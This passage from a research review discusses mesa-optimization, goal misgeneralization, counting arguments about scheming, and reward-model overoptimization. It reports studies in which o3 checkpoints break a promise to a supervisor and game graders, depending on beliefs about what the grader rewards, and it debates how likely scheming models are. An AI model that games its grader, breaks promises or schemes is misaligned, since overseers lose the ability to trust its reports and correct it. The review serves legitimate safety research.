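The researchers tested this account by repeatedly erasing the network's memory in selected channels. Erasing it in the 59 path channels reduced the share of puzzles the network solved by 57.6%, while erasing it in the other 37 channels reduced the share by only 10.5%. To check that the number of channels didn't explain the difference, they also erased the memory in a random set of 37 path channels, which still reduced the share by 41.3%. They then strengthened the parameters that extend paths by a factor of 1.4, and the network solved a puzzle on a 40 × 40 board, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards.

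Taufeeque and colleagues wrote that this answers "in the affirmative" the question of whether mesa-optimizers that act as agents exist. Their evidence for a search is strong, since the network extends, rejects and chooses between competing paths. The evidence for an explicit objective is weaker. They believe activity in the path channels works somewhat like an estimate of how good each move is, but they list several differences.

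The network's goal differed slightly from the training goal. The reward subtracted 0.1 points for every step, so longer solutions earned less, but the values in the path channels don't include length. The network usually takes the shorter route anyway, because a short path connects a box to a target sooner and then suppresses the alternatives. The researchers used this mechanism to make the network take the longer of two routes. They call the difference benign, and the network still pushes boxes onto targets.

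The Sokoban network therefore supports the claim that training can produce a mesa-optimizer, but it doesn't have the badly wrong goal that made people worry about mesa-optimizers. The keys-and-chests agent had a wrong goal, but nobody showed that it was searching. None of these experiments found both search and a badly wrong goal in the same network. Taufeeque and colleagues also say it is unresolved whether modern AI agents, which appear to reason, internally optimize a goal.

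### Which goal training produces

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues returned to Barnett's maze to ask when training can rule out the wrong goal. If keys are plentiful in 1% of the training mazes, and a key-collector scores 0 in those and a full 1 in the rest, it averages 0.99. Training is never perfect, and if it accepts any agent within 0.02 of the best possible average, it can accept the key-collector. The paper's first theorem shows more generally that an agent with the wrong goal can pass training if the situations that expose that goal are rare enough.

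The proposed remedy is to train the agent against an opponent that chooses mazes to maximize regret, the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score. Against a key-collector, it would choose only mazes with plentiful keys, where the regret is 1. A second theorem shows that if training brings the worst-case regret within 0.02 of its minimum, the agent will also score within 0.02 of the best possible in any new mixture of the same mazes.

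In the experiments, most training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, while the test mazes had 10 keys and 3 chests. Ordinary training failed until about 10% of the training mazes had plentiful keys, much more than the 2% that had been enough in CoinRun. An opponent that knew the best possible score for each maze prevented the failure even when such mazes were extremely rare. But an opponent that had to estimate this score from the agent's past results did worse than ordinary training. An agent rarely gets a high score by luck in a maze with few chests, so this opponent underestimated how much better the agent could have done.

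The theorem also requires that designers can create the revealing situations during training and reward the agent correctly in them. This is easy in the maze, where designers already know to swap the numbers of keys and chests. It would be much harder for a system acting in the real world, where designers may not know which coincidences in the training data to break.

The proofs show when an agent could acquire a wrong goal, but not which goal it will acquire. Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict the goal in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to find objects such as a red cross or a black ring in mazes. Twelve trained on one goal, and the other 96 trained on one goal and then another. Each agent then had to choose between two objects in each of 276 new environments, one for every pair of 24 objects.

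The agents were not trained to choose between unfamiliar objects, but their choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent. In about 90% of held-out pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour did, and crosses attracted them most. The agent that Langosco and colleagues tested had preferred colour, so there may be no general rule about which feature matters more.

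These results count against a simplifying assumption in Krakovna and Kramar's model of power-seeking, that training picks at random among the goals that fit it. In Brown and Young's mazes, some goals were much more likely than others. Brown and Young were able to predict this pattern by simulating how a few hidden variables, such as an agent's attraction to crosses, would change at each stage of training.

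The order of training mattered too. Agents often kept an attraction to features of their first goal after training on a second goal that lacked them. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents became more attached to it and learned less about the new features of the second goal. Companies also train language models in several stages, some of them intended to shape the model's values. Brown and Young did not test whether the pattern carries over to those models. If it does, knowing a model's last training objective would not be enough to predict what it will pursue.

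## Counting arguments about scheming

Moving the coin in a few training levels usually corrected the CoinRun agent, because an agent with the wrong goal ran past the coin in those levels. A scheming model would fetch the coin wherever it was, because it would understand that a good score keeps its developers from changing it. If no training level can expose such a model, researchers need another way to estimate how likely it is, such as counting goals.

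### Many goals, one behaviour

Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, set out the counting argument in a 2023 report, *Scheming AIs*. It has four steps:

1. A model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward, such as doing the task or getting the reward itself.
2. A schemer can have almost any goal that concerns what happens after the current stretch of training, and still earn high reward.
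3. So there are "more" high-scoring schemers than high-scoring non-schemers.
4. Other things equal, we should expect training to select a schemer.

A model whose goal is to make paperclips and a model whose goal is to fill the galaxy with copies of itself have the same reason to behave well for now. Both expect to achieve more later if nobody modifies them.

Carlsmith preferred a "hazy" version of the counting argument. He reasoned that there seem to be "lots of ways" for training to end in a schemer that scores well, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid them. He also thought that some version of the counting argument underlay most other arguments for expecting scheming.

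The fourth step turns a count into a probability. As with the 18 assignments out of 24 at the fork, this works only if every member of the set is equally likely. Mathematicians use the term "measure" for a rule that assigns weights to the members of a set, and the strict argument implicitly gives every goal equal weight. One online reader compared this to flipping a biased coin 1,000 times and getting 600 heads. Almost every possible guess about the coin's chance of heads is wrong, but we can still be confident that the chance is close to 0.6.

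### Adding four-digit numbers

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied with a parody of the argument. A network must compute something fairly specific to do well on new data, while a network that has merely memorized its training data can output almost anything on new data. There are therefore "more" memorizing networks, so by the same reasoning we should expect training to produce one. Many people once wrongly expected this of networks with more parameters than training examples.

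Their example is a network that learns to add two numbers between 0 and 9,999. There are 100 million possible pairs (10,000 × 10,000) and 19,999 possible sums. A function here assigns one of those sums to every pair, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 functions, a number with about 430 million digits. The network trained on 992 problems, which leaves 19,999^99,999,008 functions that fit the training data perfectly.

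If we picked one of these functions at random, it would have a 1 in 19,999 chance of getting each new problem right. On average, it would solve about 5,000 of the remaining 99,999,008. Roughly 1 in 10^185,000,000 of these functions would solve more than half. The software Belrose and Pope used rounded that share to zero. Yet trained networks do learn to add numbers they haven't seen.

Belrose and Pope used an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues to show that networks can represent the bad functions. The experiment rewarded image-sorting networks for doing badly on new data. The resulting networks fitted their training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on a test where guessing would score 50%. Ordinarily trained networks scored 98.5%, even though many of the bad networks lay close to the path that training took.

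This is decisive against anyone who gives every function equal weight. Its implications for scheming are less clear, because a schemer would also add new numbers correctly. Another reader pointed out that a model capable of scheming gives the right answers in training whatever its goal is, so we can't infer its goal from its success there. A third reader objected that engineers had to work hard to overcome overfitting, and that nobody has yet done the equivalent work for scheming.

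### Functions, parameters and programs

Evan Hubinger, who led the 2019 paper on mesa-optimization, agreed in the comments that counting functions is invalid, but said he had always counted either settings of a network's parameters or programs weighted by their simplicity. Many settings compute the same function, and simple functions tend to have more settings than complicated ones. In the version with programs, known as the Solomonoff prior, each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. Both measures favour simple functions such as addition, so neither predicts that networks will only memorize.

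A small example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a model has learned to help in situations 1 and 2, which occur in training, and meets situations 3 and 4 only afterwards. Since it can either help or not in each later situation, four functions fit the training, and only one of them always helps.

Now suppose the model is a network with two parameters, *w* and *b*. It multiplies the situation's number by *w*, adds *b*, and helps if the result is zero or more. Let *w* be −1, 0 or 1, and *b* be 0, 1, 2 or 3. Ten of the 12 settings fit the training. In the eight where *w* is 0 or 1, the network helps in every situation. In the other two, *w* is −1, and the network stops helping at situation 3 if *b* is 2 and at situation 4 if *b* is 3.

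The count of programs depends on the programming language. In language A, "always help" takes 2 bits and each of the other three functions takes 4. Language B has a short command for checking whether training is still going on, so "help only in training" takes 2 bits and the others take 4.

| What we count | Weight of each | Share that always helps |
|---|---|---|
| Functions | Equal | 1/4 |
| Parameter settings | Equal | 8/10 |
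| Programs in language A | Halved for each extra bit | 4/7 |
| Programs in language B | Halved for each extra bit | 1/7 |

All four calculations start from the same training data. The models that people worry about would already have a concept of being in training, so behaviour that depends on that concept might not be complicated for them. Language B may therefore be less rigged than it looks. The table doesn't show which row resembles real training.

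Turner had read a draft of Belrose and Pope's essay and published a similar critique a week after theirs. He did not accept Hubinger's answer. Hubinger agreed that nobody understands the space of parameters well enough to make the argument effectively, so Turner did not see how Hubinger's arguments could have rested on it. He considered the Solomonoff prior even less relevant than a count of functions, which at least had something to do with neural networks.

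Turner thought parameters were a much better thing to count. He cited some evidence that the share of parameter space a function occupies is a good guide to how likely training is to find it. But someone would still have to estimate how much of that space leads to scheming, and he considered the matter closed until someone made that estimate. He limited his claim to models that get ordinary pretraining and light training on human feedback, not systems that developers deliberately train to act autonomously.

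Readers kept arguing about whether a repaired version was still a counting argument. One asked what the counting added if simplicity supplied the weights. Another answered that adding up weighted possibilities is how anyone calculates a probability, and that under every reasonable measure most goals still differ from human values. The first replied that this argument seemed to rule out things that already work, such as assistants that follow instructions in languages their instruction training didn't cover.

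### Whether there are goals to count

Someone could accept the addition example and still count goals. Belrose and Pope discuss the philosopher Michael Huemer's proposal to allow equal weights only for whatever is most fundamental in explaining the outcome. If a model has a "goal slot" that drives all its behaviour, we could apply equal weights to the goals that might fill it without applying them to behaviour, and the parody would fail.

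Belrose and Pope deny that models have such a slot. They see a goal as a convenient description of a pattern in behaviour. For example, a frog snaps at small black dots, which in its pond are nearly always flies, and they think it is a mistake to ask whether the frog is *really* after flies or dots. They also think training only has to produce the right behaviour in the situations a system is likely to encounter.

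They add that an explicit objective needn't lead to scheming. For example, a hospital system might generate many surgical plans and pick the one that a classifier rates least likely to end in a malpractice suit. Given enough plans, it might choose one in which staff clean the operating room forever and never operate. It would be unlikely to choose a plan for hacking its own server, because the classifier learned what safe plans look like from ordinary medical records.

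The frog is a less comforting example than Belrose and Pope suggest. Its behaviour goes wrong when somebody rolls lead pellets past it, and the argument about scheming concerns situations that similarly differ from training. The CoinRun agent's attraction to the end of the level was also only a pattern in its behaviour, but it was still the wrong pattern. Belrose and Pope concluded that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously in future systems was perhaps 0.1% or less. Their objections to counting can't justify a figure that low, since an invalid argument for scheming isn't evidence against it. It has to rest on their other claims, including that training favours functions whose output changes little when the input does, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle cue.

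### Carlsmith's reservations

Carlsmith had never put much weight on the strict version. In the report, he wrote that the hazy version moved him "somewhat" and was mainly a step towards agnosticism. He later welcomed the criticism and said that people had given arguments about scheming too little direct attention.

Carlsmith had also looked for reasons why training might disfavour schemers. A schemer has to work out that behaving well serves its goal, then keep checking whether it's time to stop. He compared this to planning a crime in a surveillance state where the police constantly set traps. He also imagined two people stacking bricks for a million years, one who loves the work and one who wants the pay to make paperclips. The first will probably stack better, though Carlsmith gave this argument little weight.

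Carlsmith tried to estimate whether scheming would use more of a network's resources than it freed. Suppose a network can perform 10,000 steps in sequence for each input and a schemer uses ten of them to decide to behave. That is 0.1% of its computation. A schemer can have a simpler goal than an honest model, which would free some parameters. But a large network already has concepts such as honesty, and he estimated that representing one takes at most a millionth of its parameters, or 0.0001%. The share of computation used is then at least a thousand times the share of parameters freed. Carlsmith called the calculation hazy and noted that it might not apply to models with a memory, which needn't repeat the decision for every input. He also thought that training might be too noisy for either difference to matter.

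The dispute over the strict argument narrowed. Hubinger and the critics agreed that nobody should count functions equally, and Carlsmith's preferred version claims much less than the one Belrose and Pope parodied. The two sides still disagreed widely about the probability of scheming, since "substantial weight" is hard to reconcile with 0.1%. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a forum post from May 2026, describes the form of argument, which is still in use, as an inference that holds "absent any strong reason" to expect the rarer outcome. On that description, the disagreement is about whether anyone has such a reason, which depends on what training does.

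### Giving a model false beliefs about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied this directly in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They asked whether reinforcement learning makes a model care about its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it has a concept of its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A reward-seeker behaves identically to a model that simply wants to do what its developers intended whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell the two apart, the team from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research changed what models believed.

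They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks. In the first copy's documents, graders preferred list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, and users preferred ordinary loops. In the second copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. Both copies then wrote code. The "grader gap" is the first copy's rate of using comprehensions minus the second's, so rates of 80% and 30% would give a gap of 50 points. A model that followed users instead would have a negative gap.

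The documents had to set two authorities against each other because a model could otherwise infer that they agreed. In an early trial, researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, and it then read that European law favoured comprehensions. The model inferred that the leadership must support European law and began using comprehensions.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to checkpoints saved during a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The grader gap, averaged over 14 coding tests, tended to grow during training. The gaps between users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law changed comparatively little, so the model wasn't just becoming more obedient to everyone.

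The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, also tested honesty. The model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
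| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint looks honest or dishonest depending on what it has read about its grader. The gap between the two copies is more informative than either copy's rate, because the documents may have made both think about honesty more than usual. To check the method, the team also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, that other researchers had trained to cheat for reward. Its gap on comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original.

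People who worry about scheming can point out that this model's good behaviour was conditional, and that ordinary training could not have revealed the condition. But the result doesn't show scheming, because the definition of reward-seeking covers both a model that wants a high score so that it can pursue something else later and one that wants the score for its own sake, which Carlsmith doesn't count as a schemer. Critics of counting arguments can add that the model acquired a motive closely tied to its training, rather than one of the countless arbitrary goals in step 2.

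The study is also awkward for Turner because he wrote in a 2024 essay that nobody had ever used reinforcement learning to train a system that intentionally seeks to maximize reward, and some o3 checkpoints come close to that description. When a user asked one for a random odd number, it noticed a stray note about a grader that rewarded even numbers and answered 4. But Højmark and colleagues accept Turner's more basic point that a model can earn high reward without having any concept of reward.

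It isn't clear how general the effect is. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it in Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of training, and did not find it. Training differs greatly between models, so this doesn't refute the o3 result, but it counts against assuming that all reinforcement learning has the same effect.

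### How a habit spreads

A measurement of one training run doesn't explain why the gap grew. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for such explanations. It quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, and the team checked it against several training set-ups. They hope that measurement will provide common ground for testing arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

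Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, arrived at the Price equation, which biologists already use to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait in a population. Here the population is the set of answers a model might give, and a trait can "hitchhike" if it tends to occur in answers that score well, even though nobody rewards the trait itself. Their estimates closely matched what happened in the language models they trained.

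Suppose that 20% of a model's answers involve reasoning about the grader. These earn 0.9 on average and the rest earn 0.6, so the overall average is 0.66. If each round of training multiplies an answer's probability by its reward, which is a simplification, the Price equation gives

change in share = covariance of reward and trait / average reward = 0.048 / 0.66 ≈ 0.07

The share rises from 20% to about 27% in one round and passes half in the fourth. A trait that starts in one answer in 10,000 would pass half in the 23rd round. So if we know that a trait is rare at the start, we can predict little about how common it will be at the end unless we also know how much it helps.

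Varied training could strengthen this effect. If 1,000 updates are spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, a habit that helps with one kind has about ten chances to be reinforced, while one that helps with all of them has 1,000. In *Physics of RL*, a toy model of reward-seeking, even a very rare tendency to think about reward comes to dominate if the training is diverse enough. Van der Weij and colleagues likewise predict that more varied training, with the same amount of computation, favours strategies that work everywhere. Hubinger argued similarly in 2019 that varied environments favour networks that do their own searching, but researchers can now vary the training and measure what happens.

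The equation is much less informative about the case that worried Carlsmith, in which an honest model and a schemer earn exactly the same reward. Selection then doesn't change the ratio between them, however long training lasts. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* makes a related point, treating reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that training would favour about equally. The outcome then depends on how common each motive was before reinforcement learning began. Geodesic's *Toy Models of Initialisation Effects on RL Dynamics* studies how such starting points shape what training amplifies.

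For this part of the problem, researchers still need a measure over motives, but that measure is now a fact about a particular model at a particular checkpoint. Small differences in reward could also matter more than Carlsmith expected. If the extra reasoning reduced a schemer's reward by 0.1% in every round, the ratio of schemers to honest models would fall by 63% after 1,000 rounds. If a schemer lost no reward, or gained some by exploiting grading mistakes that an honest model would not exploit, the ratio would stay the same or rise.

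## Models of optimizing an imperfect proxy

Graders make mistakes, so training a system on a grader's scores can go wrong even if the system never schemes. Some researchers expect a very capable system with a slightly wrong objective to cause a disaster, while others expect it to fall somewhat short of the best result. Thorstad gives the example of a system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea. Its goal is wrong, but that alone gives it little reason to disempower humanity. Russell had made a similar point to Yudkowsky about a goal that is only 0.1% off.

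Work on imperfect proxies usually starts from Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people turn it into a target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) traces the modern wording to 1996 and the idea to earlier work, including a 1975 paper on monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart. The law doesn't specify how bad a measure becomes or how quickly, and researchers have built several small models to try to answer that.

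### A score with an error in it

Suppose that an answer's proxy score *X* is its true value *V* plus an error, and that the error is independent of *V*. If *V* and the error both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, an answer that scores 4 owes half of its score to luck on average, so its expected *V* is 2. Gao and colleagues give the general formula:

expected *V* = *X* × variance of *V* / (variance of *V* + variance of error)

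If the error has a variance of 3, the expected *V* at *X* = 4 is only 1. But in both cases a higher score means a higher expected *V*, so more selection keeps helping.

This changes if the error has a heavy tail, meaning extreme errors are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. In the last column below, the error follows a standard heavy-tailed distribution, Student's *t* with three degrees of freedom, while *V* still follows a bell curve.

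| Proxy score *X* | Expected *V*, bell-curve error | Expected *V*, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.04 |

The error's tail matters because it determines the most likely way to get a high score. If *V* and the error both follow bell curves, a *V* of 2 plus an error of 2 is about 55 times as likely as a *V* of 0 plus an error of 4, so high scorers usually have some of both. With the heavy-tailed error, a score of 20 is less than 10⁻²⁰ times as likely to come from a *V* of 10 and an error of 10 as from a *V* of 0 and an error of 20. Nearly all the top scorers are therefore ordinary answers with enormous errors, and their *V* falls back to average.

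In a 2023 forum post, *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa concluded that you can optimize as hard as you like if the error is light-tailed, but shouldn't optimize too hard if it is heavy-tailed. "Catastrophic" is a strong word for a *V* that only falls back to its average. Thomas and Kwa chose it by analogy with catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses a skill but doesn't become much worse than random at it. They knew that other researchers had already modelled how pursuing one goal can damage another, and wanted to show that optimization could fail even without such a conflict.

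### What the objective leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who values several attributes of the world and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. Because resources are limited, improving one attribute eventually requires worsening another.

Their example is a system that recommends content. The designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and the community's well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers put only the first two in the objective because the others are harder to measure. Suppose the four attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and can't go below zero. As the system moves resources towards revenue and engagement, the total can rise to 20, when all four are at 5. But the system keeps going until revenue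 and engagement both reach 7.07 and the other two fall to zero, for a total of 14.1.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if optimization converges, every attribute left out of the robot's objective ends at its minimum. If one were any higher, the robot could lower it and use the freed resources to raise its score. The proof assumes that such a trade is always available, that the robot optimizes fully, and that nobody changes its objective.

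A fall from 16 to 14.1 is small. Utility can fall without limit only if the omitted attributes can fall very far and further gains in the measured ones are eventually worth less than the resulting losses in the omitted ones. Suppose that revenue of *a* adds 10√*a* to utility, well-being adds its own value, and the amounts of revenue and well-being always sum to 100. Utility is 100 when revenue is zero and 125 when revenue is 25. If revenue rises to 100 and well-being falls to zero, utility is back at 100. If well-being can fall to −300, revenue rises to 400 and utility is −100. At a well-being of −2,400, utility is −1,900.

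The recommender also helps to evaluate the green tea example. If the designers include all four attributes but give revenue 10% too much weight, the system settles at a total of 19.98, compared with the best possible 20. This error lowers the total by less than 0.1%, while leaving out two attributes lowers it by 29%. In this model, Thorstad and Russell are right about slightly wrong weights, and those who expect disaster have a much better case when the objective leaves out attributes.

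In 2019, LeCun argued that people could add terms to an objective after seeing bad behaviour. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this can work. The person tells the robot which attributes matter most to them at that moment, lets it optimize for a short time, then updates the list. For this to work, the robot must not waste resources, change the world faster than people can react, or stop them from changing its objective. A robot that could sacrifice an omitted attribute for almost no gain would have to be switched off immediately. Another remedy is to hold all the omitted attributes constant, as the side-effect penalties in the gridworlds are meant to do, but this is difficult when nobody has a full list of them.

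### Rewarding the means

A small error can do great harm in other environments. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies objectives in which reward is confused with value, where a state's value includes the rewards it is likely to lead to. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to be healthy. An assistant that can't tell which is true may treat eating vegetables as an end when it is only a means to health.

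The MDP has three states. A common state is worth 0, an intermediate state is worth −1, and the goal is worth a large amount, for example 100. Each attempt to leave the common state has a 1% chance of success. An agent that succeeds passes through the intermediate state to the goal, then returns to the common state. An agent that always tries to move on earns an average of 0.97 points per step.

Now suppose the proxy scores the intermediate state as +1 instead of −1, because that state leads to the goal. An agent that stays there collects 1 point per step, while one that moves on averages only 0.99. The optimal policy for the proxy is therefore to stay, which earns a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible average. An error of 2 points on a scale from −1 to 100 is enough to cause this.

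The three-state MDP behaves differently from the recommender because its options form a different shape. The recommender's best states lie on a smooth curved surface, so a small change in the weights moves the optimum slightly. The MDP's possible long-run averages form a flat triangle, so a small change in the scores can move the optimum from one corner to another. This happens when high rewards are difficult to revisit and a poorly rewarded step towards them is easy to repeat.

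Marklund and colleagues also showed how such an error could arise in training. A common method learns rewards from people's choices between short stretches of behaviour, and assumes people judge only what happens during each stretch. If people also consider where the behaviour leads, the method can learn value in place of reward. In an earlier experiment on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent trained on a learned reward climbed a ladder that was on the way to a key and stayed on the top rung.

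The main theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues admit that their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real cases. Designers would also notice an agent that stayed on a ladder. In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) suggests that a system should keep learning what people want as it acts. For example, King Midas's genie could have asked him whether he wanted his food to turn to gold.

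### A curve that rises and falls

Gao and colleagues measured what happens when a language model optimizes a learned proxy, in this case a reward model, which is a network trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of those labels to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized GPT-3 models against the smaller reward models and checked the results with the gold model.

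They optimized in two ways. In best-of-*n*, the model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores change the model itself. To measure how far the answers had moved from those of the original model, they used KL divergence, which is zero when the two distributions of answers are identical. With *d* as the square root of this divergence, they fitted two curves:

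- Best-of-*n*: gold score = *d*(α − β*d*)
- Reinforcement learning: gold score = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Both curves rise, peak and fall. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, for example, the best-of-*n* curve peaks at a gold score of 1.25 when *d* is 2.5, which corresponds to picking from about 1,400 answers. The score returns to zero when *d* is 5.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their curves fell more slowly. A larger language model didn't reach its peak noticeably sooner. This is mildly reassuring about more capable models, but the study compared only two sizes.

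The model with two bell curves can't explain the fall, because under that model more selection always helps. Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mostly to the proxy's mistakes about answers unlike those it was trained on. If longer answers were usually better in its training data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length after added length stops improving the answer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that, with GPT-4 as the judge, the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

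### Staying close to the original model

Developers often penalize a model during training for KL divergence from its starting point, hoping to keep it where the reward model is reliable. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that this can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed.

Suppose that one answer in a million has an error above 1,000. A policy that gives such answers 1% of the time raises its average reward by about 10 points or more, with a KL divergence of only about 0.08. If one answer in a trillion has an error above a million, a policy can gain the same 10 points by giving such answers once in 100,000 times, with a divergence of only about 0.00015. If the errors instead followed a bell curve with a variance of 1, a policy that gave answers with an error above 1,000 1% of the time would have a divergence of about 5,000.

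Kwa and colleagues proved that when the reward is heavy-tailed, some policy can earn an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the original model. If the true value *V* is light-tailed, that policy is no more useful than the original. The theorem doesn't imply that training would find such a policy, and Kwa and colleagues thought it more likely that reward and divergence from the original model would grow together. They also proved that if *V* and the error are light-tailed and independent, and *V* has no upper limit, the expected *V* grows without limit as the designers relax the penalty on divergence.

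They then measured the tails of two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. Most of the scores roughly followed a bell curve, although Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. Random sampling can miss the most extreme cases, so they also used an attack algorithm to find sequences that Starling scored very highly. If a policy used the best one 1% of the time, its divergence would be 13.35, but its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. In the theorem, by contrast, a policy can gain enormous reward with very little divergence. They couldn't rule out a heavier tail, because there were more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences.

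Light tails should have made further optimization safe, but Gao and colleagues had seen the true score fall. Kwa and colleagues thought the most likely explanation was that the errors were not independent of the true value. In one of their examples, the proxy is exact except for ordinary answers, those with *V* between −1 and 1, where it is noisy but correct on average. An extremely high score then almost always comes from an ordinary answer with a lucky error, so *V* ends up no higher than 1 however strong the selection. An early online reader of the 2023 post had already suggested that dependence was much more likely than heavy tails to cause trouble.

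Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated Gao's type of experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and asked how much the amount of preference data matters. They trained proxies of up to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score each one reached. In their theory, where true rewards follow a bell curve, the best possible gain grows roughly like

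√(the smaller of log *M* and *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the permitted KL divergence. Designers should therefore allow more divergence as they collect more data, but only in proportion to log *M*. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log *M* by only about 40%.

The formula explained 99.2% of the variation in peak scores for the smallest proxy. A formula using log *M* explained 99.0%, so these results can't distinguish between the two, but they rule out growth in proportion to *M* or its square root. Aouad and colleagues concluded that optimizing a reward model resembles using noisy comparisons to pick the best of many draws from a bell curve. This supports the light-tailed picture for such systems, but the team has not yet tested the formula with human preferences or by training a policy.

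### How much a designer would have to specify

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) return to the worry about far more capable agents. They agree that most known cases of systems exploiting a faulty reward are benign, and they cite the 2019 thread between LeCun and Russell as one sign of how much researchers disagree. They define a catastrophe as a result clearly worse than an agent could achieve without knowing anything about its environment or what people want.

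Their theorem concerns objectives that score only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. It gives a minimum for the information about people's preferences that a safe objective must contain:

bits needed ≥ *D* / *p*

Here *p* is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. *D* measures how much better the results must be than those of pursuing an arbitrary objective. In a simple version of the model, suppose that one outcome in 1,000 is safe and the designers want a safe result half the time. *D* is then about 4 bits, and if *p* is one in a million, they need at least 4 million bits. *D* is divided by *p* because most safe outcomes will turn out to be impossible, so the objective must also rank many alternatives correctly.

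Four million bits is only half a megabyte, which is no obstacle, but Marklund and colleagues expect the real numbers to be far larger. For a coding agent, an outcome is the entire future record of what it observes. Specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and the objective might have to cover millions or billions of them. Nobody has measured these quantities for a real agent.

The more questionable assumption is that rewards are independent across outcomes, so learning that one outcome is good tells the agent nothing about a similar one. Reward models are useful because they generalize from one case to another. Marklund and colleagues partly relax the assumption by grouping similar outcomes and letting the agent generalize perfectly within each group, but not between groups. They argue that the agent could still need an enormous amount of information, and they leave other kinds of generalization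 to future work. Someone who expects networks to learn broad features of human values can therefore accept the proof without expecting a catastrophe.

They also proved what they call Goldilocks' law. Under a mild condition, even very little information about people's preferences is enough for some proxy to beat blind action, if the agent optimizes it only gently. If the agent optimizes it too much, it does worse than if it had acted blindly. Gao and colleagues' curves have a similar shape, but their gold score measures the quality of answers to text prompts, so even a very low score isn't a catastrophe in this sense.

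### Who accepts the measurements

These models turned part of a disagreement based on intuition into questions that researchers can answer by measurement, such as where the true score peaks and how heavy the tails are. This has narrowed the dispute about current reward models. Kwa and colleagues proved a result that would support the pessimists, but the reward models they tested didn't appear to meet its main condition. They also accepted that the independence assumption behind their optimistic theorem seems to fail in practice.

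None of this has settled what would happen with more capable systems. Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might break down once a system could deliberately manipulate its reward model, which the systems they tested could not do. Kwa and colleagues expected that some future rewards could have heavy-tailed errors. Trading profits, for instance, are heavy-tailed, and a designer who capped an agent's reward for them would remove its reason to care about huge losses. Aouad and colleagues expect the problem to get worse with long-running agents. These cautions are sensible, but they mean that good results from today's reward models can do little to reassure a pessimist.

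Thorstad can also accept the measurements showing that a true score falls after its peak and still doubt that an agent would disempower people. He thinks an agent would do so only if it valued some achievable goal strongly enough to outweigh the harm of disempowering them. The dispute over disempowerment has moved from whether a proxy can fail under optimization pressure to whether a capable agent's objective would leave out something vital, and whether people could correct it in time.

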